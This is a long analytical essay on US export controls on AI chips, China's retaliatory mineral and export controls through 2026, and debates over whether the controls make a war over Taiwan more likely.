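BIS issued its next major controls on 2 December 2024, and China responded the next day. CCTV reported that the commerce ministry had banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The ministry also said it would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States, and warned that anyone in any country who passed such goods on to Americans would face legal consequences. The 2023 mineral controls had applied to buyers everywhere, but the new ones applied specifically to the United States and tried to bind foreign middlemen, as American rules do.

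That month a trade expert told China Daily that China does not act "tit-for-tat". The one-day gap makes this hard to believe about the timing, though it may be closer to the truth about the purpose. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry think tank, later argued in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the controls primarily serve China's own security and development goals. Chinese officials may have wanted the ban for their own reasons and kept it ready until Washington moved.

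### Who broke the Geneva deal?

In 2025 the US also began responding to Chinese countermeasures. Rare earths first entered the dispute because of tariffs, not chip controls. On 2 April Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, and two days later China matched them and began to require export licences for several rare earths. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and carmakers and arms makers in many countries depend on magnets made from them. On 12 May, in Geneva, the two governments agreed to remove or suspend most of the new tariffs, and China agreed to suspend or cancel its non-tariff countermeasures.

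Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing who advises the commerce ministry, described what followed in a blog post that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The day after the Geneva statement, the US Commerce Department issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing protested on 15 and 19 May. Washington softened its press release but not the guidance, and from 23 May it restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, then chip design software and supplies for China's state aircraft maker. Cui cites foreign reports that Washington was pressuring China because it was resuming rare earth exports too slowly.

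In CSIS's account, by contrast, China stopped rare earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the guidance on Huawei, and the US imposed its restrictions in response. Cui mentions no such halt. An official in Washington could thus sincerely believe that China cheated first by failing to deliver the minerals it had promised in Geneva, while an official in Beijing could sincerely believe that the US did by attacking Huawei one day after the deal. This is what one would expect under the spiral model.

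Yet the two governments settled the quarrel within weeks. Xi and Trump spoke on 5 June, and by 10 June their negotiators in London had agreed that China would license rare earth exports and Washington would lift its new restrictions. According to CSIS, Washington also agreed to allow H20 sales and, at least implicitly, to hold off on new export controls on China. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had made any concession on export controls in talks with China, after long insisting that they were a non-negotiable security matter. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that a few weeks of pressure on rare earths had achieved more than years of complaints.

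The H20 concession did little to reassure Beijing. Cui observed that between July and August, Beijing stopped hoping for further relaxation and focused on whether American chips were secure and on protecting Chinese ones. He attributes the change to continuing signals from Washington. Members of Congress tried to block the H20 sales, and Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China. Representative John Moolenaar proposed letting China buy only chips slightly better than its own, while holding its total computing power below a tenth of America's. His proposal wasn't US policy, but it gave Chinese officials a reason to see permitted chip sales as a way of keeping China dependent.

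### The ten days before China's October controls

By Cui's chronology, the next round began on 12 September, just before trade talks in Madrid, when Washington added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. China opened two investigations the next day. One was an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips, which are mostly older designs that handle power and signals, and the other was into US discrimination against China's chip industry. Both governments then listed more of each other's companies. BIS announced the affiliates rule on 29 September, and on 8 October it added 16 more mainland organisations to the Entity List. Cui counts about 20 new US restrictions since the Madrid talks.

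On 9 October the commerce ministry answered with seven announcements. The most far-reaching would require companies outside China to get a Chinese licence to sell certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The ministry also adopted an ownership rule like the American one. The next day Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

Cui denies that this was an escalation. He points out that the United States had used similar rules for years, and that since October 2022 it had claimed authority over some chip-related goods bound for China if they contained any controlled American content, however little. China controlled just over 900 items and the United States more than 3,000. China had 82 organisations on its export control list, while the United States had about 1,100 from mainland China on its Entity List. American civilian companies could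 still apply to buy rare earths.

These comparisons help show how unusual China's legal methods were, but they count rules and don't measure their effects. Cui discusses a Council on Foreign Relations argument that the American equivalent of the rare earth controls would be to require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with US technology. Cui sees restraint in China's decision not to single out the United States, but for the same reason the controls also threatened European and Japanese manufacturers that had no part in the dispute. China's response could have done more economic harm than the affiliates rule.

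Cui writes that reciprocity need not be "equal in scale", and that its aim is to deter further harm and encourage a return to cooperation. In other words, he recommends that China follow the deterrence model in dealing with the United States.

American officials, by contrast, said China's October controls came "out of the blue". One told the Financial Times that China could not have written such complicated rules in two weeks and must have used the affiliates rule as an "excuse". Cui concedes that China had been preparing for years. The Party called in 2019 for laws that would apply abroad, and by December 2024 China had regulations for using export controls that way. The affiliates rule therefore explains the timing of China's response better than the design of its controls.

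The US trade representative said that China's controls surprised him, while the Chinese government said that it had warned Washington through an official channel. Cui believes both accounts and suspects that American departments did not share the warning with each other.

### What the Busan truce suspended

Trump and Xi reached the truce at Busan three weeks after the October controls. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its own ownership rule and its claims over foreign goods containing rare earths. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But most measures from earlier rounds of the dispute remained, including the main US chip controls and the rare earth licences that China had introduced in April.

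In September 2026 both governments agreed to extend the arrangement briefly, until 10 January 2027, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). In November Washington extended its suspension of the affiliates rule. China continued to suspend a 24% tariff, special port fees and measures against 27 American organisations. It also kept the October 2025 rare earth controls suspended, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

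The truce did not end retaliation over other disputes. On 5 August 2026 China tightened export controls on drones, banned dealings with six American organisations and began a security review of imported printers and copiers. The commerce ministry blamed American sanctions over Xinjiang and restrictions that the US telecoms regulator had imposed since Busan. Its published complaints did not include chip rules. The ministry called its response "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

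### Has China answered the remote access rule?

The commerce ministry's threat of 17 November 2026, which Global Times reported, applied only if Washington persisted with the rule. Two days later Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

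China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November, the date given in Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026). Instead, on 24 November, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. Zhou called the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility".

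No Chinese countermeasure against the remote access rule was publicly known by late November. Beijing's most visible decision after the rule was to renew a concession. Xi had a practical reason to avoid a fight while hosting the summit, and the rule's exceptions reduced its damage. According to Stan, Chinese companies may still use overseas computing power for recommendation systems and rent capacity in data centres in the United States.

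China may still retaliate later. The Micron review came almost six months after the October 2022 controls, and the August 2026 package responded to grievances that had built up since Busan. The new minerals deadline also keeps the option open. It falls soon after the truce is due to end and shortly before the mid-February deadline for overseas data centres to obtain US licences.

### Bargaining leverage

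The speed of the reversals in 2025 suggests that both governments were using restrictions as leverage. Washington had no plausible security reason to restrict ethane, and it dropped the restriction once China agreed to release rare earths. China suspended its October controls within weeks, before most of them could have much effect. CSIS calls the spring 2025 measures "merely bargaining chips" and regrets that both governments used export controls this way.

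China's growing leverage also helps explain why its later responses to chip rules were much harsher than its first ones. In 2022 Beijing could punish a few American companies, but by 2025 it could stop assembly lines in several countries. It therefore had more reason to expect threats to make Washington back down.

But bargaining doesn't explain everything China did. Washington restricted chip design software for only a few weeks, yet CSIS found that Beijing moved funding to Chinese makers of such software and did not return to its earlier, slower pace after the restriction ended. Continuing to spend on a replacement makes more sense as insurance against another sudden cut-off than as a way to win concessions.

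Parts of the deals are also unwritten, which makes it hard for either side to show that it kept its promises. According to Stan, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the Busan truce rests on an informal bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. When the remote access rule came out, Beijing called it a breach of the leaders' consensus. US officials, meanwhile, had complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

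### Domestic politics in both countries

Events inside the United States may explain the remote access rule better than anything China did. Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026) describes a scandal over the private life of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, including an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. That suspicion does not prove espionage, but PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reported that the affair was fuelling debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. Analysts in The Star's *How Nvidia CEO's troubles, US midterms may tighten China chip curbs* (2026) thought the scandal and Democratic gains in the midterm elections could revive efforts to limit Chinese access to AI infrastructure.

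The scandal probably affected the timing and politics of the rule more than its substance, since the House had passed its own remote access bill in January. White House officials were also commenting on possible export controls in the annual defence bill by late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The White House may have been in a hurry, or may not have trusted the agency to be tough enough.

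Chinese officials also have domestic reasons to time their responses carefully. The Party Congress of October 2022 gave them a reason to stay quiet, and so did the Shenzhen summit four years later. Domestic politics may also have encouraged larger measures in between, since a government that describes American policy as containment could look weak if it never retaliated. It is difficult to show that this pressure caused any particular countermeasure, because Chinese leaders do not debate such decisions in public.

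### Learning from American law

Chinese officials have also learned from the United States how to restrict trade. Cui describes China's October 2025 controls as based partly on American precedents, and credits Paul Triolo with comparing the two countries' rules. China introduced its own version of the foreign direct product rule more than five years after the United States used that rule against Huawei in May 2020, but it adopted the American ownership rule in only ten days.

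China could copy American law even if the two countries' fears weren't feeding each other. Any large state that controls a scarce resource may want to control how it is used abroad, and an American precedent makes such controls easier to defend. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covered some deployments of Chinese models abroad, but not access through websites or apps. It came a month before the US remote access rule, so it wasn't a response to that rule. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, much as American officials have said of their own controls.

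China developed its export control system partly in response to American pressure, but it can also use the system in other disputes. In January 2026 it imposed export controls on Japan. Over the first two months, its exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and its rare earth shipments by 78%, according to public data that CSIS cites.

### What fits the spiral and deterrence models?

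US controls clearly led to Chinese countermeasures. From 2023 to 2025, Beijing usually responded to major US moves, and its responses became faster and eventually larger. Cui's account of the summer of 2025 also fits the spiral model, because in it Chinese officials discounted a US concession when other signals from Washington still looked hostile.

The evidence that Chinese countermeasures led to new US controls is much weaker than the evidence for the reverse. Washington wrote most of its chip controls in response to Chinese technical progress, Nvidia's redesigned chips or gaps in earlier rules, rather than Chinese retaliation. The clearest exceptions are the software and ethane restrictions of late May 2025 and Trump's tariff threat that October. In both cases the two governments reached a deal within about three weeks. These exchanges briefly resembled a spiral, but the quick settlements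 suggest that each government still believed the other would honour a bargain.

The deterrence model has a mixed record too. China's restraint after the October 2022 controls and the remote access rule could mean that firmness works. But the affiliates rule was also firm, and China responded with its largest countermeasure. The model predicts new demands after an American retreat, and Beijing did ask for relief on high-bandwidth memory soon after Washington allowed H20 sales. After the larger retreat at Busan, however, Beijing mostly kept to the truce, and in May 2026 it apparently did not press for relief from the chip controls.

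Events since 2025 better fit the explanation that both governments have learned that pressure produces concessions. Washington found that restricting software could help restore the flow of rare earths, and Beijing found that threatening the rare earth supply could get the affiliates rule suspended. Either government could apply pressure again even if it understood the other correctly. The danger is that each prepares stronger measures for the next negotiation, and the other has to judge whether it plans to use them or only bargain with them.

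Cui suggests limiting this danger with a standstill, in which neither government would introduce new restrictions before or during talks. CSIS proposes negotiated limits on how countries use export controls, including standards for listing companies and applying rules abroad. Either proposal would be difficult for Washington. A standstill would have prevented it from issuing the remote access rule days before Trump met Xi, even if officials believed Chinese companies were exploiting a dangerous gap in the controls. CSIS also wants governments to stop trading security controls for economic concessions, but China has little reason to give up its rare earth leverage if the chip controls are not open to negotiation.

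## Does reading the controls as containment make war more likely?

Evidence that the chip controls make Beijing more hostile is not by itself evidence that they make war more likely, because two governments can distrust each other for decades without fighting. *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares the controls with the programme through which the United States and its allies denied advanced technology to the Soviet Union. That programme ran throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers never fought an open war.

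The controls would lead to war in this way only if Chinese leaders believed they were hostile, concluded that China's position was worsening with time, saw force as a remedy, and then used it. Good evidence for one of these steps is only weak evidence for the others.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe the controls are hostile | Internal texts and costly policies that treat them as an attack | Internal texts that treat them as ordinary trade policy |
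| They conclude that time is against China | Talk of a closing window, earlier military deadlines | Advice to wait, choices that reduce readiness now |
| They see force as a remedy | Plans to capture chip factories or cut off America's supply | Signs that an attack would gain China little |
| They act | Military moves after new chip controls | Only economic or diplomatic responses |

Taiwan is the obvious test of the argument. The Party claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might defend it. Taiwan's TSMC also makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*.

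### A fear older than the controls

Chinese leaders probably do regard the controls as hostile. The Party has told its own officials that Washington wants to contain China, and the government has turned away badly needed American chips to reduce China's dependence on them.

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) gives a reason why American assurances were always likely to fail. When a technology has both civilian and military uses, a rival has to guess which use a country intends. Under Xi, Chinese companies have grown closer to the state and the military, so American officials found it harder to separate civilian buyers from military ones and restricted the whole country. Even if their aim was purely defensive, the resulting rule hit China's civilian economy. One semiconductor expert said that five years earlier he would have called such rules "an act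 of war".

But Beijing's fears go well beyond chips. Scobell and He (2026) describe an instinctive belief among Chinese leaders that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. A government that already believed this would see chip controls as confirmation, and would be very unlikely to change its mind if Washington lifted them. It is therefore hard to tell how much the controls add to Chinese hostility, and the effect may be modest.

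### Is time running out for China?

Japan in 1941 is the standard example of economic restrictions pushing a country to fight before it grew weaker. According to Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025), Japan bought about three-quarters of its oil from the United States and the Dutch East Indies. As Japan expanded in Asia, Washington froze its assets and embargoed oil. Japan's leaders saw their reserves running down, and that December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture Southeast Asia's oil. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about the sanctions history *The Economic Weapon*, discusses "temporal claustrophobia", the feeling that time is closing in, and parallels between Japan's position and the chip controls.

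The comparison between the chip controls and the oil embargo on Japan is weaker than it looks. A navy uses up its oil, but chips keep working for years, and China makes more of them each year. Japan had also been fighting in China since 1937, so the embargo did not make it an aggressor, though it probably affected when and where Japan attacked next.

Recent analysis also suggests that Beijing feels little urgency about Taiwan. In *Why China Waits* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Amanda Hsiao and Bonnie Glaser argue that Chinese leaders expect unification to become easier and demand less of China as the country grows stronger. They say that China's success in the 2025 trade war and the rise of DeepSeek made Beijing more confident that it could withstand American economic and technological pressure. They cite Liu Guoshen, a leading Chinese scholar of Taiwan policy, who argued in February that China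 should not devote too much of its strength to Taiwan for now and should let its continued development settle the question.

Xi's purge of the military also suggests that he does not think he has to fight soon. According to Hsiao and Glaser, he has removed about half of his top commanders, which has probably made it harder for the armed forces to plan and carry out complex operations. If he thought he had to fight soon, he would have had a strong reason to postpone the purge.

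Some evidence points the other way. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but added that this was not a decision to invade. The Party had already announced in 2020 that 2027 was a target for military modernisation, so the October 2022 controls cannot explain the date. In *Taiwan in the Shadow of War*, the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro reports hearing "more inevitability" in conversations in Beijing about Taiwan. Fingar and Lampton, in *Stopping the Spiral*, attribute China's current behaviour to perceived weakness and fragility. Scobell and He offer a way to reconcile these accounts by arguing that Beijing is confident about the Party's hold on power in the short term but much more worried about the long term.

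### What Chinese writers have said about TSMC

On 30 May 2022 the economist Chen Wenling told an audience at a Renmin University institute that "we must seize TSMC". Chen was chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group overseen by China's top planning agency, according to The Japan Times (2022). Chen was discussing what China should do if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" like those on Russia, which included freezing its central bank's reserves. Foreign summaries that quote only those four words leave out this condition. The speech came four months before the October 2022 controls, so it can't have been a reaction to them.

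The Chinese news site Guancha published Chen's argument under a title that eeNews Europe translates as "We can't let TSMC move to the US". TSMC was then building a factory in Arizona. eeNews Europe suggests that the article may have been both a diplomatic warning and a reply to an American military paper proposing that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded.

Jared McKinney of the US Air War College, who co-wrote that paper, cites Chen in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) as evidence that influential people in China weigh Taiwan's factories when they think about invasion. His other example is Chen Feng, a popular columnist who wrote in December 2022 that Taiwan's chip industry could be a "springboard" for China's economic transformation. But the headline of that column says peaceful unification is quietly dawning, so the column is poor evidence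 of support for using force. McKinney concedes that the two examples don't settle the matter.

Official bodies have also discussed the subject, mainly to attack the American proposal. In December 2021 the website of the Taiwan Affairs Office, China's government body for relations with the island, carried a full-page rebuttal of McKinney's paper. McKinney says that sources linked to China later spread the claim that Washington planned to "blow up TSMC", usually without mentioning that this would follow a Chinese invasion. The claim was useful for dividing Taiwan from the United States, but it doesn't show that Beijing has plans for the factories.

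Chen Wenling's remark had more effect on the American debate. Analysts had long described TSMC as Taiwan's "silicon shield", because a war would cut off chips that everyone needed. *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (RealClearPolicy, 2022) raised the concern that the company had become a "silicon magnet" that might attract an invasion, and urged Taiwan to convince Beijing that the factories would not survive one. That summer, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said a war would have no winners (Fortune, 2022).

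### Could China run the captured factories?

Even an undamaged factory would soon struggle to operate, because TSMC depends on suppliers that would probably stop helping. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces these dependencies. The most advanced production lines need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which need German lasers and optics. Specialty chemicals come from Japan, and chip design software is mostly American. American companies also make machines for depositing very thin films of material and for finding tiny defects, according to a separate CFR article.

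TSMC's chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the makers' engineers. Washington already bars Americans from helping advanced chip factories in China, and could extend the ban to a captured TSMC. Some Taiwanese engineers might flee or refuse to work. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, so it would also have little to produce if Nvidia and Apple stopped sending theirs. Taiwan's security chief said that China might get hold of the "golden hen" but that the hen would not lay golden eggs, according to Tom's Hardware.

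ASML can also reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely, and McKinney says the Dutch government has rehearsed doing so. An invader could try to prevent this by first cutting the 15 fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

McKinney doubts that the factories would stay useless forever, because Chinese engineers would probably find good enough solutions in time, as they did with older lithography machines. That is plausible, but it would take years, and China would be at war or under severe sanctions for much of that time. Capturing TSMC would therefore be least useful to a leader in a hurry, which is the kind of leader this argument assumes.

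*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) asks whether China could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without invading. If Taiwan gave in to political pressure, the machines and staff would at least be more likely to survive. A government that wanted the factories would then have another reason to avoid a war.

### Do the controls make war cheaper for China?

Some critics think the controls make war more likely by reducing what China would lose if it invaded Taiwan. If Chinese companies could freely buy chips made in Taiwan, an invasion would suddenly deprive them of a vital supply. McKinney argues that a company Washington has already cut off has less to lose, especially once it has found a Chinese replacement. Pham and Scholten add that America weakens its own deterrent each time it drives China to replace a foreign supplier.

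The economic theory behind this comes from the political scientist Dale Copeland, who discusses China and Russia in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022). He argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends heavily on foreign goods and expects to lose them may fight to secure them. The chip controls give Chinese leaders reason to expect such a loss. Pham and Scholten object that conquest can't solve the problem as it could with oil, because no single territory contains the whole chip supply chain.

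David Sacks of CFR argues that chips have little effect on the likelihood of war. He says Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. In Brookings (2026), Kharis Templeman similarly describes the Taiwan question as one of sovereignty and legitimacy for the Party. McKinney replies that an old ambition doesn't explain why China has waited 75 years. McKinney argues that China waited because invading would have done it more harm than good, and that chips are now part of that calculation.

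McKinney is right that what China would lose in a war matters, but the controls have probably not reduced its potential loss of chips very much. They cover the most advanced chips, while China was still importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year soon after the controls began. TSMC also still makes advanced processors for some Chinese phones, including one that Xiaomi launched in 2025. Hsiao and Glaser expect a war to bring trillions of dollars in damage, international isolation and possibly unrest that threatens the Party, and losing the chips looks minor beside those consequences.

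The effect also depends on what Washington restricts. A ban on finished chips reduces China's dependence by creating customers for Chinese ones, but restricting the tools that make chips can prolong that dependence. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asks in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) whether America and its partners should tighten controls on tools even for older chips, so that China goes on needing imports, or whether the costs would be too high.

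McKinney adds that if China fails to replace foreign chips, it may see capturing TSMC as its only option. That would make the controls dangerous whether Chinese self-reliance succeeds or fails. But the danger from failure is small if the captured factories would barely work, and Beijing has reason to believe this.

### How China could drift into war

The argument so far depends on the assumption that Chinese leaders would weigh the costs of war before choosing it. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington who used to work in Beijing, thinks they could end up at war without ever making that choice. His May 2023 essay *How China's Echo Chamber Threatens Taiwan* describes a feedback loop among China's leaders, policy experts and public.

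The loop starts when Xi calls unification essential and demands loyalty. Officials have good reason to prepare as if war were coming, and scholars compete to suggest how China could win. The media censor people who doubt that force would work, so Xi hears little dissent and may mistake the silence for support. Propaganda also persuades the public that America is a mortal threat, which makes it harder for leaders to back down in a crisis. Zhao warns that China could end up fully mobilised without Xi ever deciding to attack.

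American actions feed the loop because people in China interpret them through these beliefs. When a US general predicted war in 2025, many Chinese experts took it as a sign that Washington wanted to provoke one. Zhao reports a belief in China that a decisive move on Taiwan may be necessary to "break Western containment". The chip controls could matter here because they are among the strongest evidence Chinese writers have for containment. Zhao also thinks these beliefs are mostly sincere and that foreign governments are wrong to dismiss them as propaganda.

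In *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (Duck of Minerva, 2023), former Pentagon official Van Jackson sees the same process in the United States. Policy experts in both capitals try to outdo one another in toughness, and nobody wants to look naive about the enemy. Jackson recommends that American officials ask how any new economic restriction will feed "China's distorted view of our intentions" before they announce it.

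Zhao's essay explains convincingly how bad advice reaches a powerful leader, but gives less evidence that the pressure determines what he does. When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Chinese social media filled with demands for a forceful response, and what Beijing did disappointed many users. Chinese leaders held large military exercises but stopped well short of war. In that case, at least, they could resist the anger that their own propaganda had encouraged. Gueorguiev's 2021 surveys also suggest that the public is less warlike than social media.

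### A race to superintelligence

Advanced AI could give China a different reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that America's lead in AI also depends on chips from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to a decisive breakthrough and that the chip controls had left China too far behind to catch up, they might attack to slow the American effort. Destroying or blockading TSMC would do that even if China gained no chips from it.

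The opportunity would also shrink with time. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A Chinese leader who wanted to cut off America's supply would do more damage before then, which is a reason to act soon that the other arguments for war don't provide.

The argument that reading the controls as containment makes war more likely depends on Chinese leaders believing that an AI breakthrough is near and would be decisive, and there is little sign that they do. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as running "several different AI races", focusing more on efficient models, wide adoption and robots than on AGI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that Beijing may think the talk of AGI is exaggerated, and that politics will remain the main influence on its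 Taiwan policy.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race could end with the other country winning, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. States have sometimes launched preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous.

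Their doubts weaken if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed. A government might then risk nuclear war rather than accept permanent inferiority, much as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They think the early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering AI agents do. They also expect a race to make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing, and they cite the loosening of chip controls as evidence that Washington hasn't raced consistently either. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep calling the contest a race. By November 2026 the US government was officially calling it one, yet Beijing's strongest response to that month's remote access rule was a threat of economic countermeasures.

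### Why the controls may not add to the danger

Confidence in Chinese technology removes much of the urgency for war, because an official who expects domestic chips to keep improving has no reason to start a war to get better ones. But the same progress also means that a war would do China slightly less harm. For now the incentive to wait seems stronger, since Hsiao and Glaser find that Beijing wants to avoid a war while America still has economic and technological advantages. Their finding is less reassuring about the 2030s, when America may have fewer of those advantages.

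China can also hurt the United States without using force. Its rare earth controls won American concessions within weeks in 2025, at far less risk than a blockade of Taiwan. The political scientist Taiyi Sun argues in US-China Perception Monitor's *U.S.-China Stability is Driven by Fear, Not Trust w/ Taiyi Sun* that rare earths and chips have made the relationship more stable in the short term, because each government now fears the damage the other could do. In this respect, economic restrictions may replace force by giving an angry government another way to retaliate.

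That stability could be temporary. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that China's economic leverage may decline, presumably as other countries find new suppliers, and that it might then consider more drastic steps. NCAFP (2026), a report from an American foreign policy organisation's working group on China, warns that both governments keep adding legal and regulatory measures they can use against each other and could misjudge who has the upper hand. Such overconfidence, like fear, can cause a crisis.

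The two leaders have nonetheless kept meeting, most recently in Shenzhen just after Washington announced the remote access rule. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in July that a planned dialogue on AI governance offered both countries a way out of an escalating conflict. Talks don't guarantee restraint, but a government about to attack would have little use for a new dialogue on AI rules.

Some analysts think an American retreat would be more dangerous than the controls. The political scientist Michael Beckley has argued that containing China would do more to prevent armed conflict than accommodating it, according to US-China Perception Monitor's *Chinese Experts on ‘Delusions of Détente’* (2023). Taipei Times (2026) reported that Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned that Beijing might see American indifference to Taiwan as an opportunity to invade in 2026. Both arguments follow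 the deterrence model. But they mostly concern America's willingness to fight or to oppose China in general, and Washington could defend Taiwan firmly while selling China more chips.

### Hostility and the chance of war

China's nuclear build-up is the clearest sign that fear of the United States has changed its military preparations. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) argues that technical military needs don't explain the build-up well. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered large new missile fields, senior Chinese experts were still calling the existing deterrent largely credible. According to Zhao, Xi ordered an expansion because he expected tension with Washington to grow, then accelerated it as relations worsened and he came to see the United States as a threat to the Party's survival. Zhao writes that Xi hoped a larger arsenal would make Washington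 accept China and treat it with more respect.

The researchers found those missile fields in 2021, before the October 2022 controls, so the controls can at most have added to a buildup that was already under way. More warheads would make a war more destructive but not clearly more likely, because Chinese leaders want them partly to discourage the United States from starting one.

Chinese military pressure on Taiwan has followed events in Taiwan much more closely than it has followed chip rules. China held military exercises in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but answered the October 2022 chip controls with a trade complaint. Washington was loosening the controls in late 2025 and early 2026 when, according to Hsiao and Glaser, Chinese vessels took the unprecedented step of coming within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan.

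Beijing hasn't used force in response to the controls, but that doesn't show that the risk of war has stayed the same. Major wars are rare enough that four years of peace since October 2022 would be likely even if the risk had quadrupled. If the chance of war were 0.5% a year, there would be a 98% chance of getting through four years without one. At 2% a year, the chance would still be 92%.

Nearly all the evidence about the controls therefore concerns hostility, and very little of it connects them to a decision for war. The controls would most plausibly contribute to war during a crisis that began for some other reason, such as a collision at sea or a dispute after Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028. A Chinese leader who already believed that Washington wanted a war over Taiwan would be less likely to accept an American assurance that the collision was an accident.
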